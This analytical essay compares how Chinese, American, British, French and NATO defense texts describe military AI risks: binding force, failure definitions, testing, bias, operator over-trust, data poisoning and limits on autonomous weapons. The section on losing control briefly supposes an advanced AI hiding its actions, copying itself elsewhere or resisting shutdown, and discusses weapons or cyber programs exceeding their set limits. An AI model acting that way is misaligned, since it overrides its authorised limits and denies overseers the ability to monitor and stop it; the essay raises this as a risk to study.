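# How Military AI Risk Is Described in the Defense Documents of China, the United States, Britain, France and NATO

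## The documents and what they can show

Military artificial intelligence is software that does military tasks that used to require human sight or judgment, such as picking out a vehicle in drone video, proposing which target to strike next, or keeping a munition on course after its radio link fails. Governments that buy such software also publish papers that set out what they expect from it, what could go wrong and who must answer for its use. China, the United States, the United Kingdom and France have all published several, as has NATO, the alliance to which the last three belong. Armed forces keep most of their software, test results and operating rules secret, so outsiders rely heavily on these papers to learn how each government thinks about the dangers.

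The documents differ in their value as evidence. A few are orders, and an official who breaks one can be punished. Others are more like long speeches and contain nothing an official could disobey. A reader needs to know which documents are binding before comparing what the four countries and NATO have written about accidents or escalation.

### What military AI does today

Much military AI does routine work. Alison Stevenson, a senior official, gives operational planning, reconnaissance, bomb disposal and supply as examples in her foreword to *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's rulebook on military AI. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration renamed the Department of War in 2025, wants to give all three million of its staff access to commercial AI models. This is one of seven flagship projects in the AI strategy that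 the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. The arguments about danger mostly concern three other uses.

One is recognising targets. Developers train a model on many labelled images, and the model attaches labels and confidence scores to shapes in new video or radar data. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes automatic target recognition as already routine in Ukraine.

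Software also steers weapons, partly because of jamming. An ordinary attack drone needs a continuous radio link to its pilot, and if electronic warfare or the terrain cuts the link, the drone drifts off or falls. Navigation software lets it carry on without its pilot or without GPS. Another argument is that software could reduce the number of people needed. Bondar and Mande estimate that it takes three to six people for one small drone to hit one target, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer and a commander who makes the decision.

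The third use is decision support, in which software proposes targets, assessments or plans and a person accepts or rejects them. Ukraine's Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in Donbas. It now merges feeds from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians' chatbot reports, and tracks whose drone is where. Russia is building an equivalent called Svod. The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, built for intelligence and targeting. The Pentagon made it a formal program in March 2026. The January strategy goes further with Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents for work ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

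Autonomous weapons are a narrower category than any of this. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition depends on what the operator does, whatever technology the weapon uses. Under this definition, a drone that flies itself into a truck after a pilot has locked it onto that truck is not autonomous, because the pilot chose the target. A drone that a unit sends to search an area and attack any trucks it finds is autonomous.

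Writers often use "fully autonomous" inconsistently. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded a drone with complete autonomy from end to end, though Russia's V2U comes closest. Later in the same paper they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Both statements can be true only if "fully autonomous" means something less than complete autonomy from end to end. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs members of the US Congress, notes that international forums have no agreed definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticizes American debate for routinely conflating semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

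There is also a dispute over how much of a system counts as the weapon. Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to count the coordinating software itself as an autonomous weapon whenever it can pick a target and send something to hit it. They argue that the lethal decision now happens in the software, so a rule that covers only the munition misses it. *Just Security*'s article favours tightening the existing definitions over replacing them. This matters when reading official texts because a government can promise a great deal about "autonomous weapons" while leaving out decision-support software, which armies use far more.

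### The kinds of document

A white paper is a government's public statement of policy. It addresses foreign readers as much as the government's own forces, and it gives no orders. China uses white papers most. Its State Council Information Office, the arm of the civil government that explains policy at home and abroad, issued *China's National Defense in the New Era* in July 2019, *China's National Security in the New Era* in May 2025 and *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* on 27 November 2025. The preface to the arms control paper gives its purposes as presenting China's policies, restating the country's commitment to peace and calling on other countries to cooperate. The Chinese armed forces take their orders from the Central Military Commission.

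The November paper is also unusually direct about what Beijing thinks white papers are for. In the passage on nuclear transparency, the Information Office argues that openness about intentions and policies matters more in practice than other kinds, and cites as proof the two white papers on arms control and ten on national defense that China has published since 1995. On this view, publishing a policy is itself a way to reassure other countries, though other nuclear powers tend to ask for numbers of warheads and missiles.

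A position paper is a diplomatic document written for a particular negotiation. In December 2021, China submitted one on regulating military uses of AI to the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. Such a paper shows what a government would like others to accept. It may also contain proposals that the government expects to fail, or that would burden its rivals more than itself.

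Strategies are written more for internal readers. They set out the leadership's priorities for a ministry, its suppliers and its legislature, and where the money should go. Britain published its *Defence AI Strategy* in June 2022. NATO's defence ministers adopted an AI strategy in October 2021, and the alliance revised it in July 2024; The Cove, the Australian Army's professional reading site, gives the same two dates for the alliance's principles on responsible use. The public can read only a summary of each version of the strategy. NATO cannot discipline a member's soldiers, so each ally has to write the commitments into its own rules. The US National Defense Strategy of January 2026 and France's *Revue nationale stratégique* of July 2025 are broader and treat AI as one subject among dozens. Outside reviewers, rather than the government, wrote Britain's *Strategic Defence Review* of June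 2025, and the government then accepted its recommendations.

The American AI strategy of January 2026 works as an order. Secretary Pete Hegseth addressed it to the Pentagon's senior leaders, the combatant commanders and the directors of the defense agencies. It gave each service, command and agency 30 days to name at least three projects to follow the seven flagship projects, and gave the procurement chief 180 days to put the words "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. The order soon had consequences outside the Pentagon. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive action in February and March against Anthropic, an AI company that refused contract changes removing its safeguards.

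Principles are short lists of qualities that a system or its users should have. The Pentagon adopted five in February 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A reliable system consistently does what its makers designed it to do in the conditions they designed it for. Governable means that people can detect unintended behaviour and disengage the system or switch it off. Britain's policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, published in June 2022, also lists five: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Such lists give engineers no procedure to follow, and they are binding only if another document turns the principles into duties.

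The vocabulary also shifts between administrations. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Robustness covers performance outside the intended operating conditions, which reliability does not. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which is looser than the older wording about switching the system off.

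Directives come closest to law inside a ministry. Under the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), which governs how the Pentagon issues its own rules, directives and similar issuances set policy for every part of the department, from the military services to the Joint Staff. Directions to the public or to other agencies must go into the Code of Federal Regulations instead. A directive therefore gives a foreign government no legal claim, however firm its wording. Under a standard clause at its end, Trump's memorandum likewise creates no right that a court could enforce against the government.

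Britain's rulebook for defence AI, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), applies to all defence projects that include AI and to the staff who develop or use it. "Must" marks a compulsory step and "should" marks good practice. The cover note is less strict than the rules. In it, the ministry describes the publication as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools do not exist yet, and tells teams that cannot comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. The ministry discloses that AI helped with the cover page and foreword, and that humans alone wrote the rest. It declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because, it says, compliance depends on how a system does something. Readers can therefore learn a good deal from JSP 936 about British procedure, but very little about which weapons Britain would refuse to build.

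France's public texts are mostly advice. In September 2019, a task force in the Ministry of the Armed Forces wrote *L'intelligence artificielle au service de la défense*, a report on AI that served as the ministry's plan. In April 2021, the Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the minister, gave its opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons. The minister does not have to follow it.

| Government | Text | Date | Issuer | Main audience | Binding force |
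|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Defense white paper | July 2019 | State Council Information Office | Foreign and Chinese public | None |
| China | Position paper on military AI | December 2021 | Chinese government | States in the Geneva weapons talks | None; a negotiating position |
| China | National security white paper | May 2025 | State Council Information Office | Foreign and Chinese public | None |
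| China | Arms control white paper | 27 November 2025 | State Council Information Office | Foreign governments above all | None |
| United States | Directive 3000.09, first version | 21 November 2012 | Department of Defense | The whole department | Binding until January 2023 |
| United States | Ethical principles for AI | February 2020 | Department of Defense | The whole department | Policy, without procedures of its own |
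| United States | Directive 3000.09, second version | 25 January 2023 | Department of Defense | The whole department | Binding, with waivers possible |
| United States | AI strategy | 9 January 2026 | Department of War | Senior leaders, commanders, agency directors | Binding orders with deadlines |
| United States | National Defense Strategy | January 2026 | Department of War | Forces, Congress, allies | Guides plans and budgets |
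| United States | NSPM-11 | 5 June 2026 | White House | National security departments and agencies | Binding orders with deadlines |
| United Kingdom | *Defence AI Strategy* | June 2022 | Ministry of Defence | Staff, industry, allies | Statement of goals |
| United Kingdom | *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* | June 2022 | Ministry of Defence | Staff, Parliament, public | Policy; binds staff through JSP 936 |
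| United Kingdom | JSP 936 | November 2024 | UK Ministry of Defence | Staff who develop or use AI | "Must" binds, "should" advises |
| United Kingdom | *Strategic Defence Review* | June 2025 | Outside reviewers, for the government | Government, Parliament, public | Recommendations the government accepted |
| France | AI task force report | September 2019 | Ministry of the Armed Forces | Ministry and industry | Plan, not an order |
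| France | Opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons | April 2021 | Defence Ethics Committee | The minister | Advice |
| France | *Revue nationale stratégique* | July 2025 | French government | Whole state, allies, public | Guides plans and budgets |
| NATO | AI strategy | October 2021 | Allied defence ministers | Member states | Political commitment |
| NATO | Revised AI strategy | July 2024 | NATO allies | Member states | Political commitment |

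### Which texts still stand

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The circulating copy of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) includes a May 2017 change that only updated office titles and references. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) made substantive revisions and cancelled the 2012 version on 25 January 2023. On 5 June 2026, Trump ordered the Pentagon to issue another update within 90 days, a period that ended on 3 September, and to review the directive yearly after that.

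The 2023 text was still in force that June, when Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth with worries about the compressed timetable, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). *Just Security* described the update as pending in July. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI mandate* marked the last week of the window. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026. Under its rules, the department posts unclassified issuances on a public website, so a replacement should be visible there, but it runs a separate site for classified ones. A late or secret update remains possible, but the 2023 directive is the best available statement of American rules on autonomous weapons.

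Directive 3000.09 may have less practical force than before, even if its words have not changed. In the January strategy, Hegseth ordered a review to align all existing AI policy guidance with the new approach and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The directive is not a statute, but Hegseth names neither it nor the 2020 principles in the memorandum, and how far the board's power reaches into them is unclear. Legislative text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's collection would require the secretary to report any waiver of the directive within 30 days, with the reason and expected length. In 2026 a Senate panel also approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, which no secretary could set aside by memorandum if they became law.

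Britain's Ministry of Defence undertook to review JSP 936 at least every two years. The Cove dates version 1.1 to 13 November 2024, so a review was due by November 2026. A review does not always produce a new edition, but anyone who quotes version 1.1 as current British policy after that month should check for one.

China's most recent defense white paper dates from July 2019. It was the tenth in its series, and the Information Office still counted ten in its November 2025 white paper. The six-year gap is long for a series that began in 1998 and at first appeared every two years. As a result, the newest Chinese defense white paper predates nearly all the AI systems now in military use.

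### How to read them

An order is better evidence than a white paper of what leaders want done, because a government's own staff will act on what it tells them. If a ministry orders its engineers to test every model against a standard nobody believes in, it starts wasting money at once, and the engineers spend months on the tests. An untrue statement in a white paper for foreign readers does the government little harm until someone catches it.

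Even a published order is limited as evidence, because it also has a foreign audience and does not show whether it is obeyed. The Pentagon cleared the 2023 directive for public release and announced it in a press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, so some of the wording may be there for allies and campaigners. When reporters asked in 2023 which weapons had been through the directive's review, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders therefore could not see any case in which the rule had been used.

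White papers are useful evidence because a government that publishes a sentence accepts that others will quote it back, and its diplomats will find it awkward to refuse language it has already printed. The papers therefore provide most of what is needed to judge whether rival powers could agree on measures against accidental war, but they are weak evidence of what a Chinese general privately fears from a targeting system.

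Officials' summaries deserve less trust than the documents themselves. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has "always been in the loop". But the directive's definition of autonomous weapons includes weapons that choose and attack targets without further intervention by an operator, and the Pentagon wrote procedures for reviewing them. Those procedures would be unnecessary if the directive always required an operator in the loop. The official may have meant that a commander always decides to activate the weapon, which is a weaker assurance.

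A government's silence about a danger is good evidence that it is not worried only if a worried government would probably have mentioned it. Suppose that a government that fears a certain failure would still leave it out of a booklet on arms control nine times in ten, while an unworried government would always leave it out. The omission then raises by only about a ninth the odds that the government is unworried.

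A document may leave a subject out for many reasons. Both of the main American orders of 2026 have classified annexes. In the public edition of JSP 936, the British ministry replaced references to internal rules with the words "extant internal policy", and it says this does not materially affect the content. The ministry also lists sixteen other joint service publications, including those on health and safety, safety in procurement and risk management, so a hazard that gets little space in JSP 936 may be covered in one of them. An omission is more significant when an issuer replaces its own text and drops a subject that the old version covered, because the subject would otherwise have stayed in out of habit.

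These limits matter most for China. JSP 936 tells named officials which steps they must take before a unit uses an AI system, and no public Chinese text is known to do the same. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army, have internal regulations but publish few of them. Comparing JSP 936 with a Chinese white paper therefore means comparing working instructions with a public policy statement. Readers may wrongly conclude that China has no such rules because they see none, or assume that a white paper's language about human control binds a missile brigade.

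The same problem applies, to a lesser degree, to France and NATO, whose texts in the table are plans, advice and political commitments. Only the American and British sets include orders to staff. It is fairer to compare a Chinese white paper with a British strategy or the American National Defense Strategy, and to look in Chinese officers' professional writing for some hint of what the missing orders might contain.

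Publishing their rules makes the American and British forces look more careful than a force whose rules are not public, but it can also make them look worse, because it exposes blunt internal language. Hegseth wrote his January memorandum for commanders, in terms that few governments would choose for a foreign audience, and anyone can read it. If the Central Military Commission has sent its commanders something equally blunt about AI, that document is not public.

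## Accidents: systems that fail, mislead or are deceived

The British and American rules cover accidents in more detail than the other governments' texts, partly because engineers cannot test a weapon without knowing what counts as a failure. An accident here means an AI system does harm, or fails at its job, in a way none of its users wanted. The system may encounter a scene unlike anything in its training data, or give a convincing wrong answer. An enemy may also fool it with a plywood decoy.

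### What counts as a failure

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 counts any actual or perceived loss of intended function as a failure. The causes it lists include human error, coding mistakes, poor communications, jamming, decoys, enemy infiltration of suppliers and unexpected situations on the battlefield. Its rules aim above all to prevent failures from causing "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war and the commander's intent allow.

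A gun that does not fire at an incoming missile has also failed, but it has engaged nothing, so it falls outside that central concern. The Pentagon explains that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It does not mean reducing risk as far as possible, which a weapon could do by never firing. That is reasonable, but the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level.

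In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence defines dependability as how far a user can rely on a system's safe, secure and correct operation in a given context. People's confidence in the system must match how much they rely on it. The concept applies to a chatbot that answers personnel questions as well as to a missile seeker. Failing to detect a real target makes a system less dependable, as does detecting a false one.

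The last of the five principles in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) is that AI systems must be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". The paper briefly explains reliability and security but does not define robustness. Two years later, the ministry's JSP 936 defined all three as separate requirements. Reliability concerns how a system behaves under its intended conditions, and robustness concerns how it handles inputs outside them, much as they do in the American texts. A system can be reliable even if nobody can predict each output, as long as it behaves as intended within acceptable performance criteria. A secure system resists both accidental data loss and attack, and its links to other systems do not create new vulnerabilities.

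A system can meet one requirement and fail another. An image recogniser trained on tanks in open desert may be very reliable there but not robust, so that in Ukraine it labels every combine harvester a tank. A recogniser that works in both places is still insecure if an outsider can alter its training images. The ministry adds resilience (the ability to recover from failure) and maintainability (how easily engineers can fix and update the software), and notes that the 2022 paper mentioned neither.

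### Conditions the developers did not plan for

Engineers call the conditions a system is meant to work in its operational design domain. For a drone that recognises vehicles, the domain might be daylight, clear weather, a certain height and a certain list of vehicles. The UK Ministry of Defence writes that nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside its domain, and that even inside it AI "cannot be guaranteed to produce error-free behaviour". Few governments admit this in their published rules. Because the ministry does not expect to eliminate errors, most of the British rules are about limiting and measuring them.

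Project teams must define the operating context and make sure operators and the officials who own the risk know it. They must also limit the system by area, time or function. These limits reduce harm and make the risk easier to estimate, because a team can measure an error rate far better over one stretch of coast than over "the battlefield". A team that buys a civilian robot must work out how military conditions differ from those the robot was designed for, and test for the drop in performance.

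The ministry also asks teams to demonstrate safe behaviour outside the domain, although it concedes that they are unlikely to identify every possible input there, so in practice they can test only a sample. Once a system is in service, users must monitor both its performance and its surroundings. After an update, testers must check old abilities as well as new ones, because a model that learns from new data can lose existing skills.

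The ministry tells teams to choose carefully whether a confused system should "fail safe" or "fail operational", which means that it keeps working in some degraded form. A bomb-disposal robot can simply stop, but if a ship's missile defence stops, the crew may die.

The Pentagon handles unfamiliar conditions mainly by limiting each attack. A weapon must finish an engagement within the time, area and other constraints its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for more input. Before the weapon is fielded, its designers must also show that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct bad behaviour.

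These limits do not cover every case. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The drones are in the right area at the right time, but it is unclear whether they may hunt for single tanks presumed to have belonged to the formation. They could destroy something else without any component malfunctioning.

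### Opaque output and skewed data

Modern AI models learn their behaviour from data, and even their makers often cannot say why a model gave a particular answer. The UK Ministry of Defence explains that engineers can trace a requirement such as "ignore ambulances" to the lines of conventional code that carry it out, and back again, but that with machine learning they often cannot trace it at the lowest level. The ministry therefore requires teams to show that the training method and the data together meet the intent of the requirement. For systems with major risks, it also wants a recorded argument for choosing AI over an older technology.

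The ministry argues that when nobody can explain a system's individual decisions, people can still test how it performs overall and judge whether the risk is worth taking. Doctors use many drugs this way without knowing how they work. But a test only shows how a model behaves in conditions like those of the test. If every missile launcher in the training and test images stands on tarmac, a model that has learned to look for tarmac will pass the test and then fail in a forest. An explanation of what the model was responding to would expose the fault beforehand.

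The Pentagon uses stricter wording. It calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain, though it softens this with the word "appropriate" and ties it to the possible consequences of an error. Under the directive, the research and engineering chief oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for all the parts of a weapon that are not AI. For the AI, the task is much vaguer: to find testable requirements for the department's ethical principles. Testers must also analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour, and the directive leaves the method to them.

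Bias means a systematic error that comes from the data or the design. Most of the British text on bias is about discrimination against groups of people, a concern for any large employer, and the ministry tells teams to analyse their data and models for it. The passage on training data is more specific to combat. The data should be relevant to the operating context, complete enough to reflect the real spread of conditions, and accurate, which includes coming from the same kind of sensor as the one on the final weapon. They should also be balanced, so that rare things appear often enough for the model to learn them. For example, a recogniser with few ambulances in its training data will tend to mistake ambulances for something else.

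In its equitable principle, the Pentagon promises to take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias, and Directive 3000.09 mentions bias only where it reproduces that principle. NATO members make a similar promise in their 2021 strategy and extend it to data sets. In Washington, the word has since come to refer to political slant as well. According to CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies*, Trump's June 2026 memorandum forbids national security agencies to embed ideological bias in AI. A model without political slant could still fail to recognize trucks with snow on their roofs. The passage on military AI in China's arms control white paper does not mention bias, but this is weak evidence of China's views on the problem because the paper is a diplomatic document.

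### Operators who believe a plausible error

When software only advises, a person can stop its errors from causing harm, but this safeguard is weaker when the errors look right. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that wrong behaviour can be subtler in digital systems than in robots, because nothing visibly crashes. It also warns that credible but false output from generative AI may lead operators to make poor decisions.

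Several of its remedies aim at this. Teams must label AI systems and any documents or images made with AI. The other remedies are recommendations. Wherever an AI advises an operator, teams should identify alternative sources of information and their provenance. An expert should check the output when it supports an important or risky decision. Models should show how uncertain they are in terms their users understand, and training should include awkward cases so that people learn when to distrust the machine. In an emergency, the expert check is the step that staff at a busy headquarters would be most tempted to skip, since people adopted the software to save time.

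The Department of Defense focuses on the controls, which must show operators which actions they perform and which the weapon performs, what state the system is in, and how to turn its functions on and off. A well-designed screen of this kind prevents much confusion, but it does not show operators whether the weapon is acting correctly.

The bigger difference is in scope. The directive covers only weapons, so it does not apply to an intelligence program that recommends targets, even if a crew bombs whatever the program recommends. JSP 936 expressly covers decision-support tools and software that recognises objects in surveillance footage.

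### Enemies and linked systems

Ordinary testing assumes that no one is deliberately choosing conditions to make the system fail. In war, the enemy studies the system and looks for inputs that break it. A recogniser with a 1% error rate on random traffic could misidentify a well-made decoy every time.

The US Department of Defense requires weapons to work against enemies who adapt and take realistic countermeasures. Systems that use AI must resist spoofing, which means feeding false signals to a sensor, and testers must run repeated cyber tests. The UK Ministry of Defence also warns that an enemy can poison the training data before the weapon is built, for example by adding wrongly labeled images, and that the fault then stays hidden until the system is in use. Teams must therefore record the source of all their data, including data from suppliers. The ministry doubts that building a secure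 system once is still enough, and suggests that systems may need to monitor and defend themselves with little human help. These automated defenses can also go wrong.

In July 2026, Just Security still listed hacking, unexpected interactions with the environment and unintended engagements as vulnerabilities of autonomous weapons. Careful rules had at best reduced these problems.

A fault in one system can also cause errors in others. For example, if a recognition program mislabels a bus and a mapping program stores the label, a planning tool may then send a drone to the spot, even though the mapping program and the planning tool both worked correctly on the input they received. The UK Ministry of Defence writes that teams must consider such cascades, along with effects that emerge only when systems interact. It gives no method, and a team that owns one program may not know which others will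 use its output. The American directive calls for analysis of emergent behaviour, but its review and approval process covers one weapon system at a time. *Just Security* suggests that individual weapons could in future be parts of a larger mesh of connected platforms, which would make reviewing them one at a time less adequate.

Cascades also make it harder to find the cause of an accident. Britain's Defence Accident Investigation Branch carries out no-blame inquiries, and the UK Ministry of Defence expects it may one day investigate accidents related to AI. Investigators can only do so if every program in the chain kept a record.

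### Reliability as a promise

Most of the remaining texts consist of principles. The Pentagon's 2020 principle of reliability commits the department to "explicit, well-defined uses" for its AI, and to testing safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout a system's life. NATO's principle is nearly the same, but lists robustness instead of effectiveness and refers to NATO or national certification. The similarity is useful because a multinational force needs a shared idea of what counts as a tested system. The UK Ministry of Defence describes its principles as closely aligned with NATO's and supports the alliance's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which in 2024 was developing a certification standard for responsible AI.

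Both principles have the same weak point. They tie testing to defined uses, and soldiers regularly use equipment for things nobody defined.

The French texts have a different emphasis. The 2019 task force stressed international law, sufficient human control and the permanent responsibility of commanders. In its 2021 opinion, the Defence Ethics Committee accepted lethal weapons with some autonomy, on conditions that include control of risks. Neither text sets out a test procedure. France's procurement agency, the Direction générale de l'armement, tests and qualifies the country's weapons, so the engineering detail is probably in its standards.

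In its November 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office promises "safe, reliable and controllable" military uses of AI without defining any of the three words. The Chinese word for "safe", *anquan*, covers both safety and security, so a reader cannot tell whether Beijing has malfunctions or enemy attacks in mind. The 2021 position paper is slightly more specific, asking states to improve their ability to assess the safety of AI and to protect its data.

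The white paper also "highlights the necessity to establish a quality control system and risk response mechanism". The sentence gives no detail on either and does not claim that they exist. The white paper is far more assertive about nuclear weapons, stating that strict laws and reliable technical means already prevent accidental launches. The difference may be only in the drafting. It could also mean that China was still developing its quality control for military AI in late 2025, which would put it in the same position as Britain, whose ministry admits that many of its own tools are unfinished.

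### One recogniser under five sets of rules

A hypothetical recogniser searches drone video for mobile missile launchers. It flags 99% of the real launchers it sees and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. In one area it scans 10,000 objects, 10 of which are launchers.

It will flag about 10 launchers (99% of 10 is 9.9). It will also flag 1% of the other 9,990 objects, which is about 100 trucks, buses and barns. The operator therefore receives about 110 flags, of which 10 are right:

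$$\frac{9.9}{9.9 + 99.9} \approx 0.09$$

That is one in eleven, even though the manufacturer can truthfully advertise 99% accuracy. Software that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% of these objects correctly.

The result depends on how rare launchers are. On a test range with 500 launchers and 500 other vehicles, the same software gives 495 true flags and 5 false ones, so 99 flags in 100 are right. To get half its flags right in the field, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, a tenth of its current rate. To get nine in ten right, it could wrongly flag only about one object in 9,000.

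Whether one correct flag in eleven is good enough depends on how the flags are used. If analysts check each one against another source, the software has done an excellent job, cutting 10,000 objects to 110 while missing almost no launchers. If each flag triggers a strike, the strikes destroy about 100 wrong objects for every 10 launchers.

JSP 936 would require the team to describe the operating context, including how common launchers are, and then set performance targets for it. The team would also have to test on data separate from the training data, with a level of confidence that matches how serious a failure would be. A careful team would find the one-in-eleven figure this way, but a careless one might not. The advice to balance the data, so that the model sees enough launchers, is good for training, but if the test data have the same mix, the flags will look far more trustworthy than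 they are. The team could also meet a target for errors per object without counting errors per flag.

The UK Ministry of Defence also lets teams argue that an AI is at least as good overall as the people or technology it replaces. This benchmark is sensible, but software that matches a person's error rate can still make more errors because it handles more cases. An analyst who wrongly flags 1% of objects and looks at 500 a day raises 5 false alarms, while software with the same error rate that looks at 10,000 a day raises 100. The ministry accepts that some systems can tolerate individual errors if the overall outcome is acceptable, and it forbids the use of AI where the remaining uncertainty is too great.

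Under the American directive, the rules depend on how the recogniser is used. In an intelligence program, it falls outside the directive, though the 2020 principles still apply. If a weapon shows what the recogniser has flagged to an operator who picks the target, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous, and the testing rules apply without the special senior review. If the weapon fires on what it flags without an operator picking the target, it is autonomous. Telling a weapon to hunt for a type of vehicle does not make it semi-autonomous, because the Department of Defense does not count that as selecting a specific target. Before an autonomous weapon was fielded, senior reviewers would have to check that testing matched the possible consequences of an unintended engagement.

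The middle case is ambiguous. Suppose the system wrongly flags a bus as a target, and the operator accepts the flag and destroys it. The operator meant to hit that object but was wrong about what it was. The literal definition of an unintended engagement might not cover this. The Pentagon probably means to cover it, because its list of causes includes human error and faulty interaction with the machine, but a lawyer could argue either way.

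| Issuer | What the public texts would require before fielding | What they leave open in this case |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Defined operating context, performance targets, separate test data, failure and security analysis | Whether targets count errors per object or per flag |
| United States | Realistic tests against enemy countermeasures, if the recogniser is part of a weapon | The acceptable rate of wrong engagements; most decision-support software |
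| NATO | A defined use, with testing and certification for it | The test and the pass mark |
| France | Legal compliance, human control and control of risks | The test and the pass mark |
| China | "Safe, reliable and controllable" use | What the words mean and who checks |

No issuer in the table publishes a pass mark, and the British phrase "demonstrably reliable" doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. If testers want 95% confidence that the recogniser finds at least 99% of launchers, they need about 300 launchers in a row without a miss. At the rate in the example, they would find 300 launchers among 300,000 objects, and the enemy may not own that many launchers. Testers would have to use mock-ups or synthetic images, and the UK Ministry of Defence warns that AI may respond to different features of an image than a person does. False alarms are easier to test. About 27,000 ordinary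 objects without a false alarm would support the claim of fewer than one in 9,000, provided they are different objects rather than repeated footage of the same ones.

The American standard is "sufficient confidence". The Arms Control Association found the phrase six times in the 2023 directive and not at all in the 2012 original. It considers the new text stricter in some respects, but also a road map that makes it easier to get autonomous weapons approved. The directive's glossary includes neither the phrase nor the word "reliability". The Pentagon's research and engineering chief is responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so the numbers may exist but not be public. The Pentagon would have good reason to keep them secret, because an enemy who knew a target-recognition system's false-alarm rate could work out how many decoys to build.

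## Three meanings of losing control

"Loss of control" suggests that people can no longer stop or direct what is happening. This is worse than a recognition system mistaking buses for missile launchers, because its users can stop using it. Writers use the phrase for at least three situations. A weapon or program may exceed the limits people set for it, like a drone that leaves its search area. Commanders may lose control of events because machines act faster than a headquarters can follow, even though every machine works as designed. Or an advanced AI may escape human control altogether by hiding what it does, copying itself elsewhere or resisting attempts to switch it off.

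Official texts rarely specify which of these meanings applies, and "uncontrolled" can also have another meaning, describing people's conduct. For example, China's State Council Information Office lists "uncontrolled use of technologies" beside data theft and technological crime in the opening chapter of its November 2025 white paper, and connects all of them with a lack of international rules.

### Systems that exceed their limits

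Most of the binding rules deal with this kind of failure. Under the American principle of governability, which the Department of Defense repeats in Directive 3000.09, AI must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences. It must also be possible to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. The department does not define either verb. Presumably, disengaging stops what a system is doing at that moment, such as firing at one aircraft, and deactivating shuts the whole system down.

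NATO adopted nearly the same principle in 2021 for all types of AI applications. Its version adds "appropriate human-machine interaction" and calls for "steps, such as disengagement or deactivation", so deactivation is only one example of a possible response. A member could instead give a faulty program fewer tasks or assign a person to check its output. The looser wording suits an alliance that also runs supply software, where a shutdown might do more harm than the fault, but it also allows a member to leave a faulty system running.

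Neither principle specifies who must notice the unintended behaviour, or how quickly. The directive is a little more precise about operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets themselves while a person watches. That person must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If a gun attacks a new target every ten seconds and its operator needs forty seconds to spot a mistake and react, the gun will attack four more targets before the operator can stop it. The definition therefore implies some limit on how much faster a weapon may act than its supervisor can react, though the department gives no figure.

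Other autonomous weapons do not need such a supervisor, and many could not have one, because nobody can recall a drone by radio if it is built to finish its mission without a radio link. For these weapons, the Pentagon relies on built-in limits on time and area. A drone that cannot finish its mission within those limits, and has no link to ask an operator for more input, can comply only by breaking off the mission.

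The limits work even if no one notices a fault, but a drone can stay within all of them and still hit the wrong thing. This could happen if a swarm sent to attack a tank formation arrived after the tanks had scattered.

The directive also covers less than it appears to. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon. Engineers would still have to follow the design rules and build in the limits, but senior officials would not have checked them. The directive also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities. A program that spreads through an enemy's network and then into a hospital's computers is a clear example of a system exceeding its limits. Among the public American rules described here, only the general principle of governability covers such a program.

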